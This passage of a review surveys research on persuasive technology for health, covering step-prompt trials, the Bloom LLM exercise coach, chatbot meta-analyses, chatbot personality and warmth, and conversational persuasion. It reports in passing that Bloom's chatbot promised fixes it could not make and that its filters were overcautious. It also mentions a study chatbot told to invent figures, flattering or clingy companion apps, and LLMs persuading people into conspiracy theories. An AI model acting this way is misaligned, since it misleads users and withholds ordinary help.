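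A half-hour step count can also rise without the day's total rising, for example when a prompt leads a user to take her noon walk at eleven. HeartSteps also had an evening prompt that asked people to plan the next day's activity. For this prompt, the researchers counted steps over the whole next day, which avoids the problem but brings in more variation from weather, work and other factors.

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reused the trial's data but left out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the app.

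Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe later versions of HeartSteps. In the second version, a learning algorithm decided when to send walking suggestions to increase steps in the next half-hour. For the third, the team is changing the aim to improving how people feel about physical activity, because recent research suggests that these feelings predict long-term activity better than short bursts of walking do. The new suggestions pair a walk with something pleasant. If the research is right, an algorithm that maximises steps in the next half-hour could choose messages that increase walking at first but discourage it over the following months.

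### An algorithm that chose the prompts

A much larger trial has tested whether an algorithm can choose better prompts than chance. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group got no prompts beyond the Fitbit app's standard reminders. The other three also got one prompt a day, at 6 am or 3 pm, from the same collection of about 155 messages. For the second group, the app picked the theme and time at random. For the third, it favoured themes that matched the obstacles people had reported in an initial survey, such as difficulty planning. For the fourth, an algorithm chose the prompts and learned from the results.

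After each prompt, the algorithm received a score:

(steps in the next 24 hours − usual steps) / usual steps.

If someone who usually took 6,000 steps took 6,600 after a prompt, the score was 0.10. Each week the researchers retrained the algorithm on the scores so far, and each day it predicted which of 12 combinations of theme and time would get each person to walk the most. It still tried some combinations at random to keep learning.

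| Average steps per day | Month before | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random prompts | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Prompts based on the survey | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Prompts chosen by the algorithm | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

In the first month, people who got the algorithm's prompts increased their daily steps by about 296 more than people who got no prompts, and by 218 more than people who got random ones. In the second month, the differences were 210 and 147 steps, and the smaller one could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues had chosen four main comparisons in advance, all for the second month, and none was statistically significant. The four did not include the comparison between the algorithm's prompts and no prompts.

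The standard deviation of daily steps between people was about 2,100, so 210 steps is an effect size of about 0.1. That could still matter across millions of users, since a notification costs almost nothing to send. But the results cover only 7,711 people, or 57% of those who enrolled. The rest withdrew, turned out not to qualify or recorded too few days, and people who stopped wearing their tracker may also have cut back on walking.

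The group without prompts also increased its steps, by 390 a day in the first month. Warmer weather may have contributed, since people joined between February and June, and they may have signed up because they had already decided to walk more. Without this group for comparison, a company could have credited its random prompts with an extra 467 steps a day. The trial's estimate of their effect was 78 steps a day, which could easily be due to chance.

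The survey-based prompts did no better than random ones, even though they are closest to how a designer would use a catalogue of patterns, finding the obstacle and choosing a message to match. Lee and colleagues suggest that answers given once at the start don't capture obstacles that change from day to day. The survey-based group also got the most messages about finding places and opportunities to be active, and users gave these the fewest thumbs-up.

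Participants' opinions were also unreliable in other ways. In the exit survey, 49% of respondents in the group that received no prompts said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family. They may have been thinking of Fitbit's ordinary reminders, or being polite.

### Points, levels and a garden

Points turn feedback into a reward, and levels divide a distant goal into nearer ones. Someone who earns ten points for each walk and reaches a new level every 50 points is never more than five walks from the next level. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a simpler version from Fitbit, whose watch shows fireworks when the wearer reaches the daily step goal.

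The designer has to decide what earns points. Suppose an app gives ten points for a walk and five for each day the user opens it. Someone who opens it every day and never walks collects 35 points a week, while someone who opens it on only two days and walks on both collects 30. If the company judges the app by how many people open it, it may not notice that the scoring favours the first user.

Jörke and colleagues' summary of earlier work on games for physical activity reports that points and similar features can increase engagement in the short term, but that researchers have done little work on whether they change behaviour in the long term. Leaderboards and challenges have had mixed effects on motivation, especially when people were less active. This is a serious weakness because the pattern is meant for people who don't exercise much.

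Jörke and colleagues left competition out of their app Bloom and used a garden on the phone's lock screen instead. A flower grows each time the user completes another fifth of the week's plan, and a bee appears for each walk and a butterfly for any other activity. Growth depends on each person's own plan, so someone who planned three short walks can grow the same flower as someone who planned five runs. A finished flower stays in the garden, but an unfinished one disappears and the next week's starts from nothing, which could be disheartening for someone who managed four walks out of five.

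Jörke and colleagues tested whether people could read the display by showing 100 volunteers pairs of pictures and asking whether the garden had moved forward, moved back or stayed the same. The volunteers were right 96% of the time, so the feedback is clear, but the test didn't measure whether the garden gets anyone to walk. Both groups in the later Bloom study had the garden, so that study can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the app.

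### Drawing the reasons from the user

Chatbots took over parts of the feedback loop before LLMs. In *Feasibility, Usability, and Effectiveness of a Machine Learning–Based Physical Activity Chatbot*, To, Green and Vandelanotte (2021) connected Fitbit trackers to a Messenger chatbot that sent people daily activity updates and motivational messages. A tracker can show that someone walked less this week, but not that she was working nights or had hurt her foot. An LLM coach can ask why she walked less, and can use an answer that isn't among a set of preset options.

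Many of them borrow from motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who have mixed feelings about changing. Instead of telling clients why they should change, the counsellor asks questions that lead them to state their own reasons. Suppose a user writes, "I know I should walk more, but I'm shattered when I get home." A chatbot could answer with the health benefits of walking, which she has just said she knows. With motivational interviewing it has other options:

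| Strategy | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like to have more energy for?" |
| Reflection | "You'd like to walk more, and the evening is the worst time for it." |
| Affirmation | "You kept it up for three weeks in March, even with the late shifts." |
| Advice with permission | "Would you like to hear some ideas for walking earlier in the day?" |

GPTCoach, an earlier system by Jörke's group, used GPT-4 to hold the first conversation of an exercise coaching programme in this style. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of GPTCoach with 16 participants. Independent coders judged about 93% of the chatbot's behaviour to be either neutral or consistent with motivational interviewing, a better result than for GPT-4 without the added design. Participants felt supported, but the study didn't measure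 whether they exercised more.

A chatbot may follow the method without people benefiting from it. The same review describes an experiment by Hoang and colleagues in which 140 people talked to either an LLM coach that adapted to their motivation or a simpler one. Both groups felt readier to change afterwards, but the increase was no larger with the adaptive coach. Readiness rose more among people who agreed on a plan with the chatbot, but they may have been more willing from the start.

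### How Bloom works

Bloom is an iPhone app from Stanford University. Its LLM coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo, handles goals, feedback and reminders, using a Stanford counselling programme that staff normally deliver by phone. In the first conversation, Beebo asks about the user's reasons, past experience and obstacles. It then proposes a plan for the week, such as a 20-minute walk at 8 am on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and asks the user to commit to it. The app takes workouts from the user's watch and ticks them off. It sends notifications every morning and evening, and 15 minutes after each planned activity. If no workout is recorded, the user can mark the activity as done or choose another time.

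At the weekly check-in, Beebo and the user adjust the plan. If the user completed that week's plan, Beebo offers praise, asks what helped and may suggest doing a little more. If not, it returns to the obstacles and suggests an easier activity or another time.

One set of instructions takes the model through the topics in order, and a separate check decides when each topic is finished. For each reply, the model picks a strategy from motivational interviewing, then writes a message that uses it. Ordinary code keeps the conversation at the planning stage until the software has created a plan, because in early tests the chatbot promised plans and didn't make them. During the study, the chatbot still made some scheduling errors and told users it would fix them later, which it couldn't do. Bloom ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may handle these tasks better.

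Another set of filters checks each reply for harm, including bad advice about injuries, encouragement of disordered eating and appeals to guilt. If a filter flags a reply, the model rewrites it. The filters caught 97% of the harmful replies in a test on 100 examples by outside researchers, after the team had corrected seven labels. The filters also caused some excessive caution. One participant complained that any mention of feeling unwell led to advice to see a doctor.

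### Bloom with and without the LLM

To find out what the LLM added, Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to two versions of the app for four weeks in May and June 2025. All had an Apple Watch, exercised little or moderately, and were at least thinking about doing more. Both versions had weekly goals and plans, activity tracking, the garden and notifications on the same schedule. The 26 people in the LLM group had Beebo, and their plans, messages and summaries were based on their conversations with it. The other 28 made their plans from a menu and got notifications from templates. They typed answers to the same questions about their motives and obstacles, but the app didn't use the answers.

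The comparison therefore holds most of the loop constant. The table gives the main results, with steps, exercise and distance shown as estimated increases compared with the three months before the study.

| Measure | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement: time in the app, first day to last | 126 to 12 seconds | 428 to 146 seconds |
| Belief that one's activity is good for one's health (5-point scale) | +0.76 | +1.21 |
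| Enjoyment of activity (5-point scale) | +0.22 | +0.33 |
| Confidence in being able to exercise regularly | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Steps per day | +1,648 | +994 |
| Exercise per day | +12.6 minutes | +11.7 minutes |
| Distance on foot per day | +0.75 km | +0.52 km |
| People reaching 150 minutes of activity a week | 41% to 71% | 31% to 74% |

The LLM group spent 5.6 times as long in the app and used every screen more, not only the chat. They also made more varied plans, with 3.8 kinds of activity each against 2.5, and completed slightly more of what they planned (87% against 83%). None of this led to a measurable advantage in activity.

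The step counts don't show that the LLM did harm either. Jörke and colleagues put the difference between the groups' increases at 692 steps a day in favour of the version without the LLM, but with so few people this could be chance. The figure also needs care, because their statistical model includes a weekly trend in which the LLM group gained 229 steps a day on the other group each week. As they print the equation, the gap in week *w* is

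−692 + 229*w*.

That puts the LLM group 463 steps behind in the first week and 224 ahead in the fourth, or about 120 behind on average. The trend could also be chance. Jörke and colleagues suggest that the LLM group may have improved less at first but sustained its improvement better, and they offer this as a hypothesis for a longer study.

The study was not designed to detect a difference between the groups. With 54 people, it could reliably detect only an effect size of 0.78 or more, which is close to "large" on the usual scale. Health apps and messages more often have effects of around 0.3, and detecting one that size would have required at least 352 people. An LLM coach could therefore be moderately better or worse than the menu and templates, and this study would probably have missed it.

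The increase in both groups was too large to be chance, but the app may not have caused all of it. The study had no group without the app, and it ran in late spring, while the comparison months were colder. Participants had volunteered, earned between $126 and $250, filled in weekly surveys and had a call from the researchers after the first week. In the PEARL trial (the one with the learning algorithm), unpaid Fitbit users who got no prompts also walked more.

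The survey results are weaker than the phrase "greater enjoyment" in the paper's abstract suggests. Jörke and colleagues did no significance tests on the surveys, because they asked many questions without firm predictions. The difference in enjoyment was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The difference in belief was larger, at almost half a point, and the interviews support it. One woman, for example, had come to see digging in her garden as exercise. But the question was about people's *current* activity, and someone who decides that gardening already counts might feel less need to add a walk. Jörke and colleagues expect such beliefs to help people stay active in the long run, which a four-week study can't show.

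In interviews, people in both groups most often credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them active. Few in the LLM group named the chat as the most useful feature, but participants valued it for helping them keep a plan going when something went wrong. When it rained, for example, Beebo helped one participant come up with the idea of walking round a shopping mall instead. Others wanted a coach that pushed harder, and one of them said, "The AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work."

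These comments suggest that conversation is most useful in the adjusting step, and that designers could use it less elsewhere. Some users gave shorter answers as Beebo's questions became repetitive, which left the chatbot with less information. A coach might work better if it stayed quiet in a good week and started a conversation after two missed walks. A micro-randomised trial could test this by randomly giving the user, after each missed walk, either a conversation or a button for choosing another time.

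### What the reviews count

Reviews of older chatbots are more encouraging than the Bloom study. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours* (Singh, Olds and colleagues, 2023) combined 19 trials published before September 2022, most of them about physical activity. The average effect size was 0.28 for daily steps, 0.50 for sleep quality and 0.59 for eating fruit and vegetables. These results predate LLM coaches, and Singh and colleagues rated 14 of the 19 trials as low quality.

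Singh and colleagues also included trials that only compared people before and after, which can be misleading. In the PEARL trial, the group that had no prompts and no chatbot still gained 390 steps a day in the first month. The standard deviation at the start was about 1,490 steps, so a before-and-after comparison would give an effect size of 0.26, almost the average that Singh and colleagues found for chatbots.

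Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of chatbot-based exercise interventions on physical activity, exercise habits*, avoided this problem by including only randomised trials. They concluded that chatbots look promising for increasing physical activity, particularly moderate to vigorous activity, but called for larger samples, longer follow-up and sitting time measured by devices rather than self-reported.

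*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) covers more behaviours, including smoking, stress and diet. Of 120 comparisons in 33 studies, 98 were positive, and 43 showed at least a moderate effect. The 98 positive results are less impressive than they sound, because chance alone would make about half of the comparisons positive if chatbots did nothing. The comparisons also aren't independent, since a study that measured steps, exercise, sitting and weight could count four times. Of the 43 studies in the whole review, only 14 were randomised trials, and in ten studies people used the chatbot just once.

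That review provides little evidence about current LLMs, despite its publication date. Its search ended in March 2024, and more than half of the studies used chatbots built on platforms such as Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used stricter selection criteria in *Natural Language Processing Chatbot–Based Interventions for Improvement of Diet, Physical Activity* and found more modest results. They looked only for randomised trials of chatbots that let people type or speak freely, and found seven, from 2013 to 2022. Both trials on smoking favoured the chatbot, but 281 of the 513 smokers in one of them dropped out, which weakens the evidence. Results for adults' diet and physical activity were inconsistent, and there was no evidence of an effect in children.

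### Trials of LLM coaches

The review by Silacci and colleagues is the most useful one for LLM coaches. It covers 13 studies published up to April 2026, most of which measured opinions. In one, health professionals rated prompts written by a GPT model as more suitable and more effective than prompts written by their colleagues, but no patient received them. Only three of the 13, including Bloom, measured activity objectively.

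In a trial by Sun and colleagues with 66 adults, a chatbot that used humour increased people's step counts, while one without humour did no better than the control. This is evidence that an LLM coach can change measured behaviour, though the trial was small.

Larger trials are under way or finished. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of a digital assistant for physical activity that combines an app with machine learning. Silacci's team has run a six-month trial with 280 young adults in Switzerland, the third of the studies with objective measurements. It tested an exercise partner rather than a coach. Some participants had a human partner, others had an LLM acting as one, and a control group had neither.

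Over the six months, the trial found no overall increase in activity compared with the control group, but 54% of participants dropped out, so the result is less certain. People with human partners took more steps than people whose LLM partner appeared as a cyborg. Yet participants reported a stronger working relationship with LLM partners, which were always available and encouraging, than with human partners, who were less reliable.

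## Personality, warmth and politeness in chatbots

The Swiss trial of exercise partners suggests that people who get on well with a chatbot don't necessarily become more active. Even so, designers often give a chatbot a name, a sense of humour or a tactful manner, hoping users will take its advice as they might take a friend's.

Two cards in the 2010 pack by Lockton and colleagues rest on this idea. The question on the Personality card is whether designers can give a system a character that engages users and makes it a "social actor". The example is iCat, a Philips robot that Dutch researchers used to give people advice and opinions about their washing. The idea on the Mimicry & mirroring card is to copy a user's behaviour or mood to increase engagement. Its example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions. It might reply to "I'm unhappy at work" with "Why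 are you unhappy at work?" According to the caption, people were already using newer chatbots for social engineering, which means tricking victims into giving away information or installing malware. Mirroring is useful for fraud because someone who feels understood may be less suspicious.

### iCat and the washing machine

In the iCat experiments, people did washing tasks on a simulated machine and could save energy while doing them. Some saw factual feedback about their energy use, while others got approval or disapproval from the robot. *A persuasive robotic agent to save energy* reports that the robot's social feedback had a stronger effect than facts, with or without an evaluation attached. Negative feedback, whether social or factual, led to more energy-saving actions than positive feedback. *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) later reviewed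 several studies with the same simulated machine to examine how much disapproval could add to attempts to change behaviour.

These experiments measured what participants did, which makes them better evidence than a questionnaire about the robot. But the participants had no electricity bill to pay and no muddy clothes to get clean, so a cooler wash had no drawback for them. At home, they could also switch off a robot that kept expressing disapproval.

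### Are people polite to computers?

The phrase "social actor" comes from research that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass began at Stanford in the 1990s. They argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers are machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists some of the effects they found: people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it if it was on their team. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, people also preferred computers that flattered them, and liked a computer more when it praised another computer than when it praised itself.

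People tend to be kinder about a lesson if the teacher asks them about it than if somebody else does. One of the best-known experiments, published in 1994, tested whether they do the same for a computer. The computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions, told them they had got eight right and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and their ratings averaged 5.6. Another ten did so on an identical machine in another room, and their ratings averaged 4.5. The experimenters had avoided faces, voices and even the word "I", so the students had little reason to treat the computer as a person.

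In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated this experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The effect size was −0.03, whereas the original result works out at about *d* = 1.6. The new experiment rules out an effect close to the original, although it could have missed a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

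Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to new technology. She cites studies that found social effects with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, and studies that found none with a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. But she sorts these studies after their results were known, and few people would have found a chatbot ordinary in 2003. A simpler explanation is that experiments with ten people per group often produce exaggerated results. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite whichever computer they used. The average ratings fit this explanation, since both are close to the one the original students gave to the computer's "face".

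*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people can still be expected to respond socially to LLMs, which are new and give far more social cues than a desktop computer. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original experiments mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, and were not designed for chatbots that remember their users. Both are arguments rather than tests, but *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* provides some direct evidence. It closely repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still increased people's sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019.

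### What goes into a personality

A chatbot's personality is made up of several choices that a designer can vary separately. The table uses an invented exercise coach.

| Ingredient | Example | Why people might comply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and face | "Hi Maya, I'm Robin", next to a drawing | She feels that somebody is expecting an answer | She expects abilities that Robin doesn't have |
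| Expressed empathy | "That sounds like an exhausting week." | Advice is easier to take from someone who understands | She finds it insincere |
| Mirroring | She writes "knackered", and so does Robin | Similarity makes Robin seem closer and more trustworthy | Robin copies her gloom as well |
| Authority | "Physiotherapists chose this exercise." | People defer to experts | She follows bad advice, or resents being told |
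| Optimism | "You'll have more energy by the weekend." | She expects the effort to pay off | Robin plays down a real difficulty |
| Pessimism | "You'll lose the fitness you've gained." | A walk would relieve the worry | She stops opening the app |
| Politeness | "Would you consider a short walk?" | She still feels free to choose | The suggestion is easy to ignore |

Researchers often test several features at once. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, for example, compares whole packages of human-like cues, so it can't show whether the face or the voice accounts for a difference in trust. Similarly, the users who had Bloom's cartoon bee also had the LLM, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

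Even a single design feature may work for a different reason from the one the designer has in mind. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, Sumi and Osawa (2026) had a virtual dog, cat and horse try to get people to throw away rubbish, feed the animal or leave their phones alone. In several of these tasks, expressive animals did better than a dog that only barked, and the measures included people's behaviour. Sympathy may explain this, but the expressive animals also directed people's attention and made their requests easier to understand, and a chatbot can make its request clear without looking sad. Whether each animal moved in a way typical of its species made no consistent difference.

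Mirroring is especially easy for an LLM, which can pick up a user's vocabulary and tone from a single message. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) describes how this gives an impression of mutual responsiveness and creates closeness and trust, with no mental states behind it. A designer can have the chatbot copy a user's plain vocabulary without copying her mood. If a user writes that exercise is pointless, echoing that opinion may make her feel understood but also give her a reason not to exercise.

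Appeals to authority depend on claims that users can't easily check. Xu and colleagues reviewed 39 health-robot studies, six of which used such appeals, either by mentioning scientific evidence or by presenting the robot as an expert. One robot told people that physiotherapists had programmed it, a claim an operator can legitimately make only if it's true.

### Alex and the virtual €10

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each of Alex's eight versions was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The researchers instructed the pessimistic versions to focus on loss and death and never mention hope. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

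The eight versions did not differ clearly in the amount they raised. The next table takes the ingredients one at a time.

| Measure | Pessimistic rather than optimistic | Rational rather than emotional | Submissive rather than authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Alex | 0.22 points lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Alex's competence | 0.37 points lower | 0.36 points higher | No clear difference |
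| Alex's goodwill | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.21 points higher (borderline) |
| Donation | Slightly higher (borderline) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People gave more to the pessimistic chatbot even though they trusted it less, and they felt worse after talking to it. Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic language put people in a bad mood and that they donated to feel better, an explanation psychologists call negative-state relief. The researchers didn't test whether mood caused the donations.

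The effect is also doubtful. Attitude accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations, and Genç and colleagues had predicted that optimism would raise more. Because the study tested three factors, there was roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one would reach the borderline of statistical significance even if none of them mattered. In a second task, participants divided €10 between Alex's charity and their own favourite. One pessimistic version got the largest share for Alex's charity, and another got one of the smallest. The pessimistic Alex worsened people's mood much more clearly than it raised donations, so a charity would have little reason to copy it.

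In the same experiment, each extra point of trust in the chatbot, Alex, went with about €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92. These results don't show that a more trustworthy chatbot would raise more money, because participants rated Alex after deciding on their donation, and having donated may have led them to rate it more highly. Participants in a better mood also gave more, which seems to contradict the explanation based on bad moods, unless giving had improved their mood.

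The lack of an effect for authority is weak evidence that authority doesn't matter, because many people couldn't tell how authoritative Alex was. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified Alex's attitude, but only 59% correctly identified its level of authority. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised the submissiveness, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. A team that tells an LLM to be modest should ask a few users how it comes across before testing the effects of modesty.

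Genç and colleagues also instructed the chatbot, Alex, to make up realistic figures and stories. If a real charity did this, it would be deception in Fogg's sense, whatever the chatbot's tone.

### Polite, blunt and tongue-tied feedback

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied how a chatbot should tell people that they are about to do something unwise. They asked 158 Americans to imagine two situations, one that mainly affected themselves (diet, sleep or money) and one that affected society (travel, water or voting). In the diet scenario, the person had high blood pressure and had decided to eat more healthily, but was now planning a large fast-food meal. Participants told the chatbot about the plan, and it answered in one of three styles.

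In the direct style, the chatbot told people what not to do and what to do instead. In the polite style, it asked whether they had considered an alternative. In the third style, which Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage, it seemed to let slip a blunt opinion and then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "I mean".

| Measure | Direct | Polite | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
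| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Got their attention and made them think (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers that expressed an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers that reported no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Politeness reduced reactance and produced the most intentions to change. Some people who got direct feedback wanted to do the opposite out of spite, and one wrote, "I don't want a technological parent". The intentions are less certain than they appear from the percentages, because the statistical test treated each person's two answers as if they came from different people. The meals and journeys were also imaginary, so the study did not measure whether anyone changed their behaviour.

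The word "boring" in the title is based on low surprise scores and on comments that the polite chatbot was bland or sounded automated. The three styles did not differ clearly in how well they got people's attention. Testing a single message also can't show whether people would tire of politeness after a month, when boredom would matter for coaching.

The slips amused some participants, who compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend. Others felt shamed, and one expected to be too upset to eat, which is a bad result for a chatbot that gives dietary advice. An LLM doesn't make slips of the tongue, so its hesitation is staged, and Cox and colleagues cite research in which apparent leaks of this kind could cause reactance when people saw them as manipulative. They also cite an experiment with thousands of users in which filler words made people more engaged with a voice assistant and more likely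 to comply, so ordinary hesitation may be acceptable even though staged insults are not.

The direct style was close to an order, so the experiment compares politeness with commands and doesn't test a plain statement such as "That meal has more salt than your doctor recommended for a day". Carpenter and Pascual, whom Cox and colleagues cite, studied requests between people. More people complied when a direct request was followed by a statement that they were free to refuse than with either a purely direct request or a polite one. A chatbot could add such a statement in one short sentence.

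Politeness doesn't always lead to more action. In an experiment by Rea and colleagues, also cited by Cox and colleagues, people found a polite exercise robot friendly but sometimes insincere, while an impolite robot made them feel competitive and exercise harder. The setting may explain why impoliteness helped. Someone who has started a set of squats has accepted the goal, so teasing might help them finish, whereas someone still deciding what to have for dinner can close the app if it teases them.

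### What robots add

Researchers had tested many of these features on robots before LLMs. In experiments up to 2019, people fairly consistently complied more with a robot that was physically present than with a leaflet or a phone, and more with robots that used speech and gaze. Results for the robot's character were mixed. For example, one experiment found that men and women were more easily persuaded by a robot of the opposite gender, but another didn't fully support this.

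One reason for the inconsistency is that the same label covers different behaviour. One team made its robot "credible" by giving it practical knowledge, another by having it quote an expert, and another by changing its face. A robot that expressed goodwill encouraged people to do more exercises, but their compliance wasn't related to how credible or likeable they found it, and some doubted its sincerity.

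The health robots in Xu and colleagues' review were nearly always encouraging, so there are few results to compare with those for the disapproving iCat. In nine of the 39 studies, researchers tried to build a bond between the robot and the user, for instance by having the robot use the person's name, express concern when they were tired or tell jokes. Most studies lasted a single session, including 14 of the 18 in laboratories, which is too short to show whether a bond lasts.

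Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard studied that question in the early 2000s with "relational agents", computer characters designed to build a long-term relationship with the user. Their animated exercise adviser made small talk, expressed empathy and referred to earlier conversations. In a month-long experiment published in 2005, users liked and trusted it more than a version without these social skills and were keener to continue with it, though none of these results measures how much they exercised. Sumi and Osawa likewise credit research on relational agents and sociable robots with showing that such cues can affect engagement, trust and willingness to interact.

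### Should a helpful chatbot be warm?

The argument for warmth is that it keeps people using a chatbot for the months it takes to change a habit. A patient may also find it easier to tell a kind chatbot that she hasn't used her inhaler for a week, which the chatbot needs to know to help her. Xu and colleagues cite chatbot research suggesting that a programme's success depends on the chatbot's relationship with the user as well as on persuasive technique.

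How long the benefit lasts is uncertain. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot "friend" for three weeks. They were enthusiastic at first, but with each conversation they rated the chatbot as less likeable and their relationship with it as less intimate. In other research, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks.

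Critics of warmth in chatbots are more worried that it will succeed in influencing people than that it will fail. *Talking Past the Machine* reports that people judge polite systems to be more trustworthy, although a polite tone doesn't show whether the advice is correct. Xu and colleagues propose studying caring remarks, such as "Your health really matters to me", that influence people's health when a partner says them. That sentence is usually true when a husband says it, but a chatbot says it because the operator chose the line or the model generated it, and it could lead a lonely user to expect care that nobody is providing. Companion apps that discourage people from leaving and models that flatter their users take this approach further.

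Attachment can also interfere with the target behaviour. One participant in the *Polite But Boring?* experiment wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". That feeling might help someone eat healthily for a week, but it might also lead a patient to report inhaler doses she hasn't taken, which the clinic would discover only from the inhaler's dose counter.

The two sides disagree partly about facts that an operator could measure. The clinic could write a warm and a plain version of its chatbot with the same advice, assign them to patients at random, and compare how long people use them and how many doses they take. To measure undue trust, it could show volunteers 100 pieces of advice in a practice session, ten of them wrong, and explain the errors afterwards. These results are invented:

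| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 54 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Here warmth leads people to accept 18 more pieces of good advice and four more pieces of bad advice. Although most of the extra advice they accept is good, their judgement gets worse, because they now accept wrong advice almost as readily as correct advice. That may be tolerable if the chatbot only suggests where to walk, but not if it advises people on their medication.

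## Persuasive argument in conversation

Suppose a patient skips her preventive inhaler because her brother told her that steroids weaken bones. A leaflet gives every reader the same paragraph on side effects, but a chatbot can ask what worries her, explain that an inhaler delivers a much smaller dose than steroid tablets, and give her a source if she asks. If she then admits that she mostly dislikes the taste, it can drop the subject of bones and suggest rinsing her mouth. An LLM can do this without a script for each objection.

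Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured what the exchange itself adds by comparing conversations about British political issues with 200-word messages written by the same models. Reading GPT-4o's message moved people's agreement by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and talking to GPT-4o moved it by another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the message moved agreement by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That result doesn't rule out a gain of a few points, like the one found in the larger British experiments. Some of the British gain may also come from quantity, since a nine-minute conversation contains far more argument than 200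 words.

### Labelling a persuader's moves

Researchers have to label arguments before they can compare them. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues paired online workers for 1,017 conversations and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children. The researchers then labelled what the persuaders wrote in 300 of the conversations, using a list of ten strategies. The examples below are invented.

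| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | "The charity buys in bulk, so a small gift goes a long way." |
| Emotional appeal | "Imagine being six and not knowing if you'll eat today." |
| Personal story | "I started giving after my niece was ill." |
| Foot in the door | "Even ten cents would help." |
| Personal question | "Do you have children yourself?" |

Both participants in those conversations were human. In a follow-up published in 2020, the group had a chatbot ask 790 people for donations and varied whether it presented itself as a person or a bot. Donations depended on whether people believed they were talking to a person or a bot. But they formed that belief during the conversation, and someone who suspects a bot may be less inclined to give anyway, so the result doesn't quite show that a charity loses money by disclosing that its chatbot is a bot.

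Later evidence on disclosure is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that labelling political arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite research in which the labels had no such effect. Perceived political bias may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

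Strategy labels can mislead researchers about which strategies worked. If persuaders use statistics mainly with sceptics, conversations that include statistics will end in fewer donations even if the statistics help. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments with LLMs by randomly assigning the model's strategy.

### Conspiracy theories and debates

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a chatbot's most obvious advantage over a leaflet, which is that it can respond to each person's own reasons. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there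 two months later. However, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, later research by Costello's group found that LLMs can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

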